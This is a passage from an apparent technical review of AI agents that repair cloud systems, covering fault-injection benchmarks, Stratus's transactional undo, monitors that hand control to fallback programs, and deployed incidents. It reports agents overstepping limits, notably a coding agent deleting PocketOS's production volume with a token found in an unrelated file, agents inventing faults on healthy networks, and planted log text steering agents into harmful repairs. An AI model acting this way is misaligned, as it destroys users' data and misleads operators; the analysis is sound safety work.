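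The averages also hide opposite effects. With a faulty log tool, ReAct's success at locating faults fell from 22.2% to 11.1%, but its success at noticing them rose from 50.0% to 62.5%. Without long logs to read, it used the metrics directly, which are shorter and easier to interpret. RIVA's success at locating faults fell from 40% to 20% with faulty tools, so its second check did not prevent a decline on those tasks.

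RIVA failed every task with K = 3 because AIOpsLab rarely offers three different ways to check the same thing, and the second agent kept searching for a third until it ran out of steps. Abuzakuk and colleagues suggest that RIVA continue with lower confidence in such cases. Before a risky repair, the agent could also tell the operator which check it could not make.

Returning empty text is a fairly mild fault, since an agent can see that something is missing. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a harder test, which replaces a correct result with one that is wrong but plausible. For example, a metrics tool might report 40% memory use when the true figure is 95%.

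Cross-checking also depends on the tools failing for different reasons. If each of two tools is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.05² = 0.25% of the time. If half of each tool's errors come from a database that both read, both are wrong at least 2.5% of the time, ten times as often. A thorough trial would therefore corrupt the shared source as well as individual tools. It would also include a healthy service that a broken monitor reports as down, and count any change the agent makes to that service as a failure.

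### Tickets about networks that work

Users' reports can be wrong as well. Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026), in *FaulT-Bench*, tested how agents respond to inaccurate tickets about eight emulated networks, which run real routing software. The benchmark has 200 scenarios of four types:

| Ticket | Scenarios | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a real fault correctly | 80 | 0.93 |
| Blames the wrong device for a real fault | 24 | 0.96 |
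| Gives the wrong cause for a real fault | 24 | 0.91 |
| Reports a fault on a healthy network | 72 | 0.82 |

A language model that is given the correct answer scores each diagnosis from 0 to 1, based mostly on whether it is right and partly on how well the agent explains it. The figures are averages over three agents: Claude Code, a ReAct agent built on GPT-5, and SADE, which uses the same model as Claude Code and adds written procedures for different kinds of fault.

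Wrong details in a ticket about a real fault did little harm, because the fault left evidence that contradicted them. Tseng and colleagues point out that such scenarios can't distinguish an agent that checks the ticket from one that believes it, since both find the same fault. Only a test with a ticket that reports a fault on a healthy network can distinguish them.

When the agents gave an answer on healthy networks, SADE reported a fault in 24% of runs, ReAct in 16% and Claude Code in 11%. The agents usually established that the reported symptom was absent, but then kept looking until they found a harmless feature of the network to present as the cause. SADE's procedures help it find real faults, but they also gave it more harmless features to present as causes.

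The wording of the ticket greatly affected how often agents reported a fault. Tseng and colleagues rewrote each false ticket in five ways without changing the network. The table shows each agent's fault reports as a percentage of the runs in which it answered.

| Wording of the false ticket | SADE | Claude Code | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause | 24 | 11 | 16 |
| Non-technical, certain of a cause | 20 | 7 | 20 |
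| Non-technical, only suggests a cause | 28 | 51 | 32 |
| Only suggests a cause, no names or addresses | 34 | 74 | 45 |
| Non-technical and apologetic, no cause | 32 | 20 | 39 |
| Demanding, no cause | 27 | 19 | 37 |

Confident false claims did less harm than vague ones. If a user insists that a particular router port is failing, the agent can test the port and reject the claim, but "Something is wrong with the internet" includes no specific claim to test. When tickets contained no names or addresses, Claude Code ran out of turns in 49% of runs. It reported a non-existent fault in 74% of the runs it finished, or about 38% of all runs with these tickets, and correctly called the network healthy in only about 13% of all these runs.

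The agents proposed repairs but did not carry them out, so the trial doesn't show how often they would have changed a healthy network. The benchmark also doesn't let agents ask the user questions, though a good engineer would do so when given a vague ticket. In one scenario, the complaint is that a gateway drops out "for a few seconds at random", and the correct answer is that nothing is wrong. A few minutes of testing could not establish that on a real network. It would be better for the agent to say that it could not reproduce the problem and ask when it last happened than to declare the network faulty or healthy.

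Tests that let the agent act on a healthy system would be easier to score. An injected fault may have several acceptable repairs, and the oracle has to recognise all of them. If the system was healthy and already in its intended configuration, the restoration test only has to check that the configuration is exactly as it was before the ticket arrived. This would also catch changes that the service test misses, such as a needless edit to a firewall rule that no current user depends on.

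### False blame for correct work

In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could act, using CAVE-Bench, a benchmark of 365 tasks in six fields. In each task, the agent's workspace contains correct work and the reasons for it, and the agent then receives a message falsely blaming that work for a later problem. The agent cannot reach the facts that would settle the matter, which may be on a provider's website, for example. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

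In one task, an infrastructure lead blames a website's security certificate setting for an error. The setting is correct, and no replacement certificate exists, so removing the setting would break the site's encrypted connections. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged these facts and removed it anyway. Three other models, given the same evidence, kept it and asked the provider to check. When a program replays 60 connections to the site to measure the damage, all succeed with the setting in place and all fail without it.

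Across all the tasks, the 14 models damaged correct work in 12.5% to 60.1% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, Claude Opus 5 damaged correct work in 19.7% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2%. When the stronger models caused damage, they had often already found evidence that the existing work was correct. Agents were less likely to defend work they had just completed and checked than work they had taken over from an earlier session, although the average damage was about the same. A repair agent could face this situation whenever a new alert appears soon after a successful repair and somebody blames the repair.

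In CAVE-Bench, messages from a person in authority led to more damage than other kinds of pressure. This seems to conflict with FaulT-Bench, where confident tickets did less harm than vague ones. The results may differ because agents could check the claim in FaulT-Bench, while CAVE-Bench deliberately prevents them from checking. Trials should therefore include both false reports that agents can check and false reports that they can't.

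Mao and colleagues also tested a written rule requiring an agent to present new, checkable evidence before it reverses verified work. For two models in four software set-ups, the rule reduced the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2%. But every accusation in the benchmark is false, so an agent that refused all corrections would get a perfect result. The trial therefore can't show how many justified corrections the rule would prevent.

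### Text planted in logs

Logs often record text that outsiders send to a system, so an attacker can influence what an agent reads. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker with no prior knowledge of the system can use such text to give the agent a plausible but false explanation of an error. The agent then harms the system while trying to fix the error. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) gives the attack's average success rate as 90% against agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Both models are now old, and the figure may not hold for current ones.

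Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence, AIOpsShield, that cleans the data before the agent reads it. Logs and metrics have a regular structure, and text written by users is seldom important for a diagnosis, so a program can neutralise that text and leave the rest. In their experiments, this reliably blocked the attacks and did not reduce the agents' normal performance. Neutralising the text might impair diagnosis more in incidents where that text is itself the evidence, such as a crash triggered only by one unusual customer name.

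*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) takes up this warning, arguing that designers should routinely assume that attackers wrote part of any cloud log. It lists three earlier systems that use language models for security logs or incident response, none of which treats the logs as untrusted. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also describes telemetry (logs, metrics and similar data) as a channel that an adversary can write to.

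Operators can test for this weakness with paired runs in an isolated cluster. Both runs have the same fault, but the log in one also contains a false explanation that points to a harmless dummy setting. If the agent changes that setting, the planted text influenced it. A second pair of runs without any fault would show whether planted text alone can make the agent act.

### When an agent should ask

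Asking the operator takes time, so an agent that asks about everything is not much use. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's planned change is right, *H* the cost of a wrong change and *D* the cost of waiting for an answer. If the operator's answer is reliable, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × H > D.

Suppose a wrong change would cause an hour-long outage, and waiting for the operator's answer would prolong the current outage by five minutes. The agent should then ask unless it is more than about 92% sure its change is right, since 5/60 ≈ 8%. If users are unaffected, as with most false tickets, waiting does little harm beyond taking up the operator's attention, so the agent should ask even when it is fairly confident.

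A trial can measure whether an agent asks useful questions and acts correctly on the answers only if it includes an operator who replies. FaulT-Bench accepts only a diagnosis, and CAVE-Bench fixes any follow-up messages in advance, so neither can measure this. A scripted operator who knows the true history of each setting would be enough for a first test. The results should give separate figures for real faults repaired, healthy systems changed and questions asked. In a combined score, an agent that tries to repair everything it sees could offset the damage it does to healthy systems with the real faults it repairs.

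## Checking and undoing an agent's actions during repair

Trials before deployment can't cover every incident, so some designs also check an agent's work during the repair. They block dangerous commands, or measure the effect of a change and reverse it if it did harm. Few agents can reverse their own changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works.

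### How Stratus undoes a failed repair

Stratus, one of the agents in SREGym's trials, has the most detailed design of this kind. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of four agents, one each for detecting a failure, diagnosing it, repairing it and undoing bad repairs. Only the repair and undo agents can change the system being repaired, and a fixed program controls which agent runs next.

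Each repair attempt is a *transaction*, a database term for a group of changes that either all stay or all disappear:

1. Stratus records the state of the system.
2. The repair agent issues up to 20 commands. For each change, Stratus saves the affected object's earlier state on a stack.
3. Stratus calculates how severe the failure is now and compares the result with the severity before the attempt.
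4. If severity is the same or lower, the changes stay. If it is higher, the undo agent works back through the stack, newest change first, and restores each object.
5. Stratus checks the alerts, users' requests and the health of the pods. If any check fails, it returns the system to its starting state and tries a different repair, up to nine times.

The severity of a state *s* is

μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L,

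where *A* is the number of alerts, *V* the number of violated service targets, *L* the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights are positive. A complete crash has infinite severity.

Severity may rise temporarily within a transaction. In one example from Chen and colleagues, moving work off a bad machine raises severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so Stratus keeps the change. In another, a bad software version raises severity from 15 to 30, and Stratus undoes the change.

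### Transactional no-regression

Chen and colleagues prove a safety property that they call *transactional no-regression*. If *b* is the severity when Stratus first detects the failure, then μ(s) ≤ b in every state outside a transaction. They make three assumptions:

- Only one agent at a time can change the system.
- Undo restores the state before the transaction exactly.
- The number of commands in a transaction has a fixed limit.

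The proof is by cases. Reading doesn't change the system, a transaction that Stratus keeps has not raised severity, and undoing a transaction returns the system to its state before the transaction. Severity therefore never ends up above *b*.

The limit on commands restricts how long a transaction can leave the system in a worse state. Users, such as the 18 in the example of the bad machine, still experience that state. But a very tight limit would prevent most repairs. Across all of AIOpsLab's tasks, Stratus solved none when limited to three steps in total and 53.5% when limited to ten.

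The proof also assumes that the system stays the same while the agents only read, but a memory leak or a retry storm can get worse on its own. The rule about one agent at a time covers only Stratus's agents, so an engineer or an autoscaler could still change the same settings during a transaction.

A repair can also do harm that the severity formula doesn't count. If an agent clears a connection alert by opening a firewall to the whole Internet, severity falls and Stratus keeps the change.

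### Trials with and without undo

Chen and colleagues compared three versions of Stratus, all using GPT-4o. Times and costs are averages per problem.

| Version | AIOpsLab: solved | Time | Cost | ITBench: solved | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 s | $0.16 | 2 of 18 | 267 s | $0.72 |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s | $0.93 | 9 of 18 | 1,712 s | $5.13 |
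| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 s | $0.88 | 9 of 18 | 1,721 s | $6.11 |

On AIOpsLab, letting the agent undo its actions tripled the number of problems it solved and shortened the average run by a third. Without undo, each failed attempt left the system harder to repair. On ITBench, undo didn't increase the number of problems solved, and it raised the cost by 19%. Many ITBench problems can be solved with a simple restart, which leaves little to undo.

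The AIOpsLab result is based on only 13 problems. The researchers tried five settings for the randomness of the model's output on those problems, and the result comes from the best one. The other four settings gave success rates between 33% and 56%. A newer model that more often chooses the right repair first would probably benefit less from being able to undo its actions.

### What undo can and cannot reverse

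*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for reversing an action exactly: someone has saved the earlier state in full, the agent already has permission to write it back, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

A port value usually meets all three. Suppose the record for "user-service" contains the wrong port, 9999, as in the first section. This causes two alerts and one violated target, so severity is 3 if every weight is 1. The agent then misreads a log and changes the port of a healthy service from 9100 to 9090, which adds an alert and a violated target and raises severity to 5. Stratus restores 9100 from its stack, Kubernetes sends new requests to the right port, and severity returns to 3.

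A deleted volume fails the first condition. Suppose a database's disk is full, and the agent deletes the volume and creates an empty one with the same name. The stack holds Kubernetes' record of the old volume, including its name and size, but not the data. Undo can recreate the record, but the customers' data is gone unless somebody made a copy. Stratus might not even try to undo the deletion, because the alert about the full disk has cleared and severity has fallen.

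Stratus has rules against changes it can't reverse. For example, instead of deleting a file, it moves the file to a backup volume. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may miss some destructive commands. Such commands are a real danger. An agent deleted data at the company PocketOS, as the next section describes.

A full copy of the data helps, but restoring it can erase other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that someone else had edited after the agent. Restoring the saved file always erased the other person's edits. Merging the versions kept edits to separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for somebody to resolve. Restoring an hour-old copy of a shop's database could lose an hour of orders. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that every tool record its changes under the identifier of the agent's task, so that operators can reverse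 one task's changes without undoing another's.

Messages to customers fail the third condition. If an agent restarts a mail program with a wrong setting and 4,000 customers receive a cancellation notice, undo can correct the setting but can't withdraw the notices. The company can send a correction, but some customers may already have bought elsewhere.

An agent that has lost track of the system's state is also a poor choice to undo its own work. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes how Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, failed to create a folder, did not detect the failure, and destroyed a user's files by trying to move them into the missing folder. When the user asked it to reverse this, it looked for the files in that same nonexistent folder. Stratus reduces this risk because its undo agent mechanically follows the saved stack.

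Even a documented undo procedure can be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi found that the standard way to reverse a commit in Git, a tool that tracks versions of files, does not bring back an unfinished merge. Operators should therefore test each undo procedure in the situations where an agent might need it.

### No worse than before

In the port example, undo removes the agent's mistake, but "user-service" still forwards requests to port 9999 and users still can't post. This state nevertheless satisfies transactional no-regression. An agent that changed nothing would also satisfy it, as long as the failure did not get worse on its own. Stratus left four of the 13 AIOpsLab problems unsolved, but it satisfied the property in all 13 if its assumptions held.

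The property also lets a wrong repair stay if severity does not rise. If the agent changed the port from 9999 to 8080, where nothing listens either, severity would still be 3. Stratus's final checks would detect that requests still fail, but the property does not require anyone to correct the port. Chen and colleagues argue that preventing further damage makes eventual recovery easier to achieve, but they don't prove that Stratus achieves it.

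### Checks before an action

Some actions are impossible to undo, so it is safer to check them before they run. *POLAR* (2026) criticises Stratus because operators can inspect its rollback only after the repair has run, and proposes planning the rollback before the agent acts.

The simplest check is a *dry run*, in which Kubernetes processes a command and returns the result without saving any change. It takes little time, but mostly catches commands that Kubernetes would reject anyway. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a hotel-booking application had lost its storage classes, the settings that specify what kind of disk Kubernetes should create, so its databases could not start. The dry run rejected the agent's first command because it contained an unknown option. The agent then created a storage class that requested Amazon disks, and Kubernetes accepted it even though the test cluster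 couldn't supply them.

After the final checks failed, Stratus had to delete this storage class because Kubernetes does not allow the disk supplier to change once the class exists. On the second attempt, the agent chose the cluster's own disks and created all six missing classes. Stratus waited five minutes before checking again, since an earlier check could have rejected a correct repair while the databases were still starting. The benchmark recorded a success, but the databases had received new volumes. On a real system, the old bookings would probably still be on the old volumes, and successful requests alone would not show whether that data had come back.

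Fixed rules can block whole types of command. Stratus forbids deleting a namespace (a named section of a cluster) and opening interactive sessions, among other things. According to Chen and colleagues, 10.5% of the commands from the GPT-4o version would have hung without these rules. The rules therefore keep the agent running, but this figure doesn't measure how much damage they prevent. One command in the hotel example ran even though the paper lists its form as forbidden, so operators should test such rules as well.

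In *ARBITER*, Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026) restrict the agent much further. The agent can only propose actions on a short list, which includes rolling back a release. A conventional program then checks the target, resource limits, the number of pods that may be down at once and any required approval. The program also saves the earlier state and reverses the action if a stated warning condition occurs soon afterwards. In ten trials with a faulty release, ARBITER correctly chose the rollback every time, while Kubernetes' autoscaler either added copies of the faulty release or did nothing. The trials do not show how much harm ARBITER's checks prevented. The short list also rules out some useful repairs, since none of the actions Habibi and Leon-Garcia consider would correct the port in the record for "user-service".

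Operators can also require approval for any action that the agent can't reverse exactly. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to recorded runs from two general benchmarks for tool-using agents. The rule would have required approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 times per run. If operators took five minutes to answer each request, the average run would be almost eight minutes longer. A repair agent might need approval more often, since its job is to change things.

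The rule also depends on correct labels for each action. Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with AI assistance and agreed with only 75. For 67 of the others, Sufi considered the action harder to reverse than the label indicated. An agent could therefore carry out some of these actions without approval.

A trial in a copy of the system can reveal effects that a dry run misses. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that first runs each command in a digital twin, for example to check that isolating a machine won't cut off the only working name server. The agent needs human approval for any action that can't be reversed. In the hotel example, a copy with the same disks would have shown that the databases stayed down, but the agent would have had to wait to see whether they started. The closest measurement is from network repair, where access to a verifier made GPT-5 mini's repairs safer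 but lowered its fix rate. A copy can also be inaccurate in the same ways as a digital twin, and because it contains no customers, it can't show how an action would affect them, such as by sending them a message.

### Handing over to a conventional controller

A neural policy may make several decisions a second, too fast for a person to approve each one. A monitor can check for conditions that were absent from the policy's training and, when it finds them, hand control to a simpler program. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) tested this with Pensieve, the video policy from earlier sections. The fallback was a hand-written rule that chooses the video quality based on how much video is buffered.

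They compared three monitors:

- *Novelty detection* checks whether recent network speeds resemble those in the training data. It hands over after three unfamiliar readings in a row.
- *Policy disagreement* compares the actions of five copies of Pensieve, trained from different random starting points.
- *Value disagreement* compares five networks that predict the policy's future reward.

The researchers trained Pensieve separately on each of six sets of network conditions and tested it on all six. When training and test conditions matched, Pensieve always beat the hand-written rule. In the 30 mismatched combinations, it usually did worse than the rule, and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random. All three monitors improved its worst, average and median results in these combinations.

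Novelty detection had the best worst-case and average results. Policy disagreement did much worse, with an average below that of random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that equally good policies often choose different actions even in familiar conditions, which would make disagreement a poor sign that conditions have changed. Disagreement worked better for Amir and colleagues, who used a verifier to measure it when choosing among finished policies.

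The monitors took between 0.5 and 4 milliseconds per decision, which is negligible for video. More seriously, they sometimes handed over control in familiar conditions, which made Pensieve perform worse there than without a monitor. A less sensitive monitor would reduce this problem but react later to real changes.

For a cluster, the fallback could be Kubernetes' own autoscaler. Since faults often create unfamiliar conditions, the autoscaler might have to do most of the recovery, starting from whatever state the policy left behind, such as a service with too few replicas and a long queue of requests. If a fault leaves the monitored measurements looking normal, as a wrong setting might, the monitor will never switch to the fallback.

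The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) cautions that such safeguards become guarantees only after the specific problem has been analysed. For a fallback, the analysis would have to show that the monitor hands over control in time and that the conventional controller can recover from any state in which it might take over. The self-stabilisation proof for Renaissance comes closest to showing the second.

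## Incidents and practice in deployed systems

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car rental firms. Most of the public detail comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, who works for the cloud provider Railway. Both have a stake in the matter. They agree on which command deleted the data, but not on why one command could do so much damage.

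### The deleted volume at PocketOS

By Crane's account, the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. While working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, it encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. This required a token, a secret string that authorises requests to Railway. The agent found one, which PocketOS had created to manage web addresses, in a file unrelated to its task. The deletion took nine seconds and erased production data.

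The recent backups also seemed to be gone, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes a 27 April message in which Crane said Railway had recovered the data. PocketOS had been running on the old copy in the meantime, so somebody presumably had to merge two sets of bookings.

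Crane claims that every Railway token has full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave the token in this incident too much access. Crane also claims, quoting Railway's documentation, that Railway keeps backups in the same volume as the data. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway keeps further copies off site. The recovery suggests that at least one usable copy survived, though Abdelwahab doesn't say which one Railway used. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and its API, which used to carry them out immediately, now does the same.

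When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent ran the command. A language model writes such text afterwards, and it can be plausible without matching what led to the action. Only Crane's account supports his claim that the agent broke written rules against destructive actions. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

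PocketOS could have found the weak points without any agent. Using the web-address token to delete an empty test volume would have revealed the token's powers, and trying to restore that volume would have revealed the problem with the backups. To test the agent, engineers could inject a wrong credential in an isolated account and leave a powerful token in an unrelated file. The agent passes if it deletes no volumes and either corrects the credential or asks for help. The check has to cover production as well as staging, because a check of staging alone could have passed even though the production database had been deleted.

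*Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's forum by johanstivenrengifo, describes a similar incident. The user reports asking Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error, after which the agent deleted the database and its disk and set up empty ones. This account is unverified. Abdelwahab writes that the built-in agent holds all destructive operations for the user's review. If both accounts are right, the user may have approved the change without realising that it would erase the disk.

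### Amazon's outages and the dispute over their cause

In February 2026, the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Four unnamed people said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The engineers had not obtained a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

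Amazon responded that the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It had told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production and gave staff extra training.

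Both accounts can be true. The role's permissions determined what Kiro could do, and if the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro chose the action. Restricting those permissions limits the damage from any bad choice but doesn't show how often Kiro makes one.

Rebuilding an environment can be a sensible repair when files describe everything in it and nobody is using it. Neither side has explained what the original fault was or why recovery took 13 hours. It would have been useful to test Kiro beforehand on a similar fault in a copy of the service, using the engineer's actual role. If Kiro could delete the copy without a second approval, the test would have exposed the wrong permissions. Timing a full rebuild would have shown how long a deletion could keep the service down.

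The Financial Times also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon coding assistant. Amazon first told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the earlier one hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The event may have been internal, but outsiders can't verify that.

A second dispute, in March, concerned Amazon's shopping site, which was down for nearly six hours that month. The Financial Times, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, quoted an internal note about a "trend of incidents" with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Amazon replied that none of the incidents its engineers reviewed involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred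 from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon didn't say which incident this was, so its statement doesn't establish that the wiki caused the six-hour outage.

The new controls are also in dispute. According to the Financial Times, the note required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon told Rogelberg that no such requirement exists (*Proceed with caution*, 2026). *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Amazon planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon itself mentions only updated internal guidance.

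The wiki case is evidence against relying on human approval, because a person made the change. To test for this kind of failure, engineers could give an agent an old wiki page that contradicts the live settings and check whether it notices. Testing the agent alone would miss the person's part in the failure, so they could also show the agent's advice to colleagues who don't know about the outdated page and count how many would apply it.

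### An outage caused by conventional automation

According to AWS's official account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the company's largest recent outage involved no learned agent. The outage began late on 19 October 2025 and lasted about 14 and a half hours. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses.

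One program, the Planner, regularly writes new plans for these DNS records. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect independently, so that one can fail without stopping the rest. The outage needed an unlucky order of events, shown here with invented plan numbers:

1. Enactor A checks that its plan, number 10, is newer than the one in force. It is, but A then runs into long delays.
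2. The Planner keeps producing plans, and Enactor B applies number 30 everywhere.
3. A finally writes plan 10 over plan 30 for DynamoDB's main address, relying on its old check.
4. B's clean-up deletes plans much older than 30, including plan 10, which is now in force.

The deletion emptied DynamoDB's address record and left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply a new plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

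A model checker such as Kivi could have found this order of events if given a faithful model of these programs. The model would need only two Enactors, one address and three plans, provided it treated any older plan as due for deletion. A simpler test would have been to delete the active plan in a test system and check whether the automation recovered, as Dijkstra's convergence condition requires.

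The DNS records were correct again after two hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption continued for almost 12 more hours. Each physical server at AWS needs a current lease from a management program before it can start new virtual machines. Many leases had expired during the outage, and the program tried to renew them all at once, which took so long that renewals timed out and rejoined the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, but they eventually cleared the queues by limiting incoming work and restarting some of the program's hosts. The correct repair for SREGym's retry storm is similar.

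An automatic failover then took capacity out of service because healthy machines were failing their health checks. The checks tested new machines before their network settings had arrived. Connection errors to the affected load balancers stopped after engineers switched off the failover. AWS's support site similarly blocked legitimate users when a subsystem returned wrong answers. Its designers had prepared for the subsystem failing to respond, but not for this.

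A language-model agent could make all of these errors, although none of them comes from machine learning. The stale check is especially dangerous because such agents often take many minutes over a repair, and a setting read at the start could easily change before the agent writes a new value. The agent should therefore repeat the check when it writes the new value. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the error, and began building tests of the lease recovery.

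### Permissions and approvals in AWS DevOps Agent

AWS also sells an incident-response agent, AWS DevOps Agent, which starts investigating when an alert arrives and proposes a repair. AWS advises customers to give it read-only permissions. Its access to Kubernetes clusters through AWS is also read-only, and operators can restrict it to particular namespaces.

Since June 2026, customers have been able to let AWS DevOps Agent make changes that an operator has approved. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) is a ready-made set of permissions for these changes. Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, a hands-on trial from that August, describes how this works. The customer first registers a role that sets the upper limit of what the agent may do, then switches on agent actions. When an operator approves a plan, the agent receives temporary permissions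 for the approved operations only, and every write needs fresh approval.

This would have stopped the PocketOS deletion unless a person had approved it or the agent had found another token. It wouldn't have helped with the outdated wiki, because the person believed the advice. Delegation can also get around the limits. AWS explains that DevOps Agent can write instructions for another agent, such as Kiro, to carry out. Those actions then depend on Kiro's permissions, which an audit of DevOps Agent alone would miss.

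AWS keeps a journal of the agent's reasoning and actions for later review, and a separate service, CloudTrail, records the agent's activity in the account. The CloudTrail record is better evidence of what happened. The written reasoning has the same weakness as the explanation Crane obtained, although the agent at least writes it during the incident.

### AWS's advice on failure tests

AWS publishes advice for companies that build their own agents. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* sorts failures into three categories:

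- *Dependent components*: a tool returns an error, times out or finds nothing.
- *Orchestration*: agents that work together lose messages, deadlock or act at the same moment.
- *Business processes*: somebody changes a data format, delays an approval or rejects the result, while every program still runs normally.

Teams should add a test for each production incident and shouldn't deploy a new version of the agent if it handles failures worse than the previous version.

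AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* covers fault injection. Before each experiment, the team writes down which fallback should take over, how much loss of function is acceptable and how long recovery may take. AWS recommends running experiments outside production at least monthly and holding a quarterly exercise in which staff respond to deliberate failures in a realistic environment.

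Setting the pass mark in advance is good practice, and few of the research trials in earlier sections ran long enough to catch a decline from month to month. But the suggested criteria resemble the service test, since none of them requires the intended configuration to be restored or unrelated settings to be unchanged. The examples of faulty tools are also mostly errors and empty results, whereas an outdated wiki page returns a fluent answer with no error. An operator who follows the advice would need to add checks on the configuration and tests with outdated information.

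### Vendors' success figures

AWS advertises that customers and partners who tried DevOps Agent before its general release reported up to 75% shorter repair times and 94% accuracy in finding root causes. "Up to" describes the best case, and AWS doesn't say how many incidents the figures cover, how those incidents were chosen or who judged the diagnoses. One customer, Audible, reports a lower accuracy of 84% on AWS's testimonials page.

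The missing sample size makes the 94% accuracy hard to interpret. If it meant 47 correct diagnoses out of 50, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 83% to 99%, and Audible's lower figure would not be surprising. With 5,000 incidents, the interval would be less than two percentage points wide.

The time savings depend on guesses about how long the work would have taken without the agent. Western Governors University resolved one disruption in 28 minutes instead of "an estimated two hours". Zenchef, a restaurant software company, reports an investigation that took 20 to 30 minutes and thinks its engineers would have needed one to two hours. Staff may well estimate correctly, but a vendor is also more likely to publish its customers' best results.

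Both stories concern diagnosis, and in Zenchef's case the agent's findings went to an engineer. SREGym's results showed that a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a successful repair, so a figure for root causes doesn't measure how often repairs succeed. To judge repairs, an operator would need to know how many changes the agent proposed, how many were approved by people, how many later had to be reversed, and how often the same fault came back.

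### Counting incidents without counting successes

Public incident reports overrepresent failures, while testimonials overrepresent successes, and neither source gives a failure rate. One deleted database in 100 repairs would be much more alarming than one in 100,000, but nobody has published how many repairs agents complete without trouble.

Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Outsiders can't check this without knowing how many changes involve such tools. Roytburg gives a figure of four severe incidents on the shopping site in one week, and Amazon links one incident to AI. Suppose that both are describing the same four, and that AI tools are exactly as risky as other ways of making changes. If they play a part in 5% of changes, the chance of exactly one AI-related incident in four is

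4 × 0.05 × 0.95³ ≈ 17%.

If they play a part in half of all changes, it is 25%. One in four would be unremarkable either way, so it is almost no evidence about relative risk.

Publication is also selective. AWS commits to a public report only when an event has broad and significant customer impact, and Amazon says the Cost Explorer outage did not. That outage became public because employees talked to a newspaper, and the PocketOS case because its founder was angry enough to write about it. Repairs that leave a wrong setting behind without affecting users are unlikely to become public, although these are the failures that restoration tests are meant to find.

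Several reports of the PocketOS deletion are also less independent than they look. The AI Incident Database lists the deletion on its *Railway API* page, but its summary relies on press coverage. Information Age's account, for instance, takes its details from Crane's post and Abdelwahab's reply.

Causes remain uncertain even after a long official report. The Pragmatic Engineer points out that AWS's summary of the October outage doesn't explain why the outage took so long to resolve. The Register blamed the departure of experienced staff, which the summary doesn't mention. Incidents involving learned agents are even harder to explain, because the same model may act differently on the next attempt. Investigators would need to replay the incident many times, with the original prompt, files and permissions, to learn whether the agent's choice was rare or typical. Neither PocketOS nor Amazon has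 published enough information for anyone else to do this.
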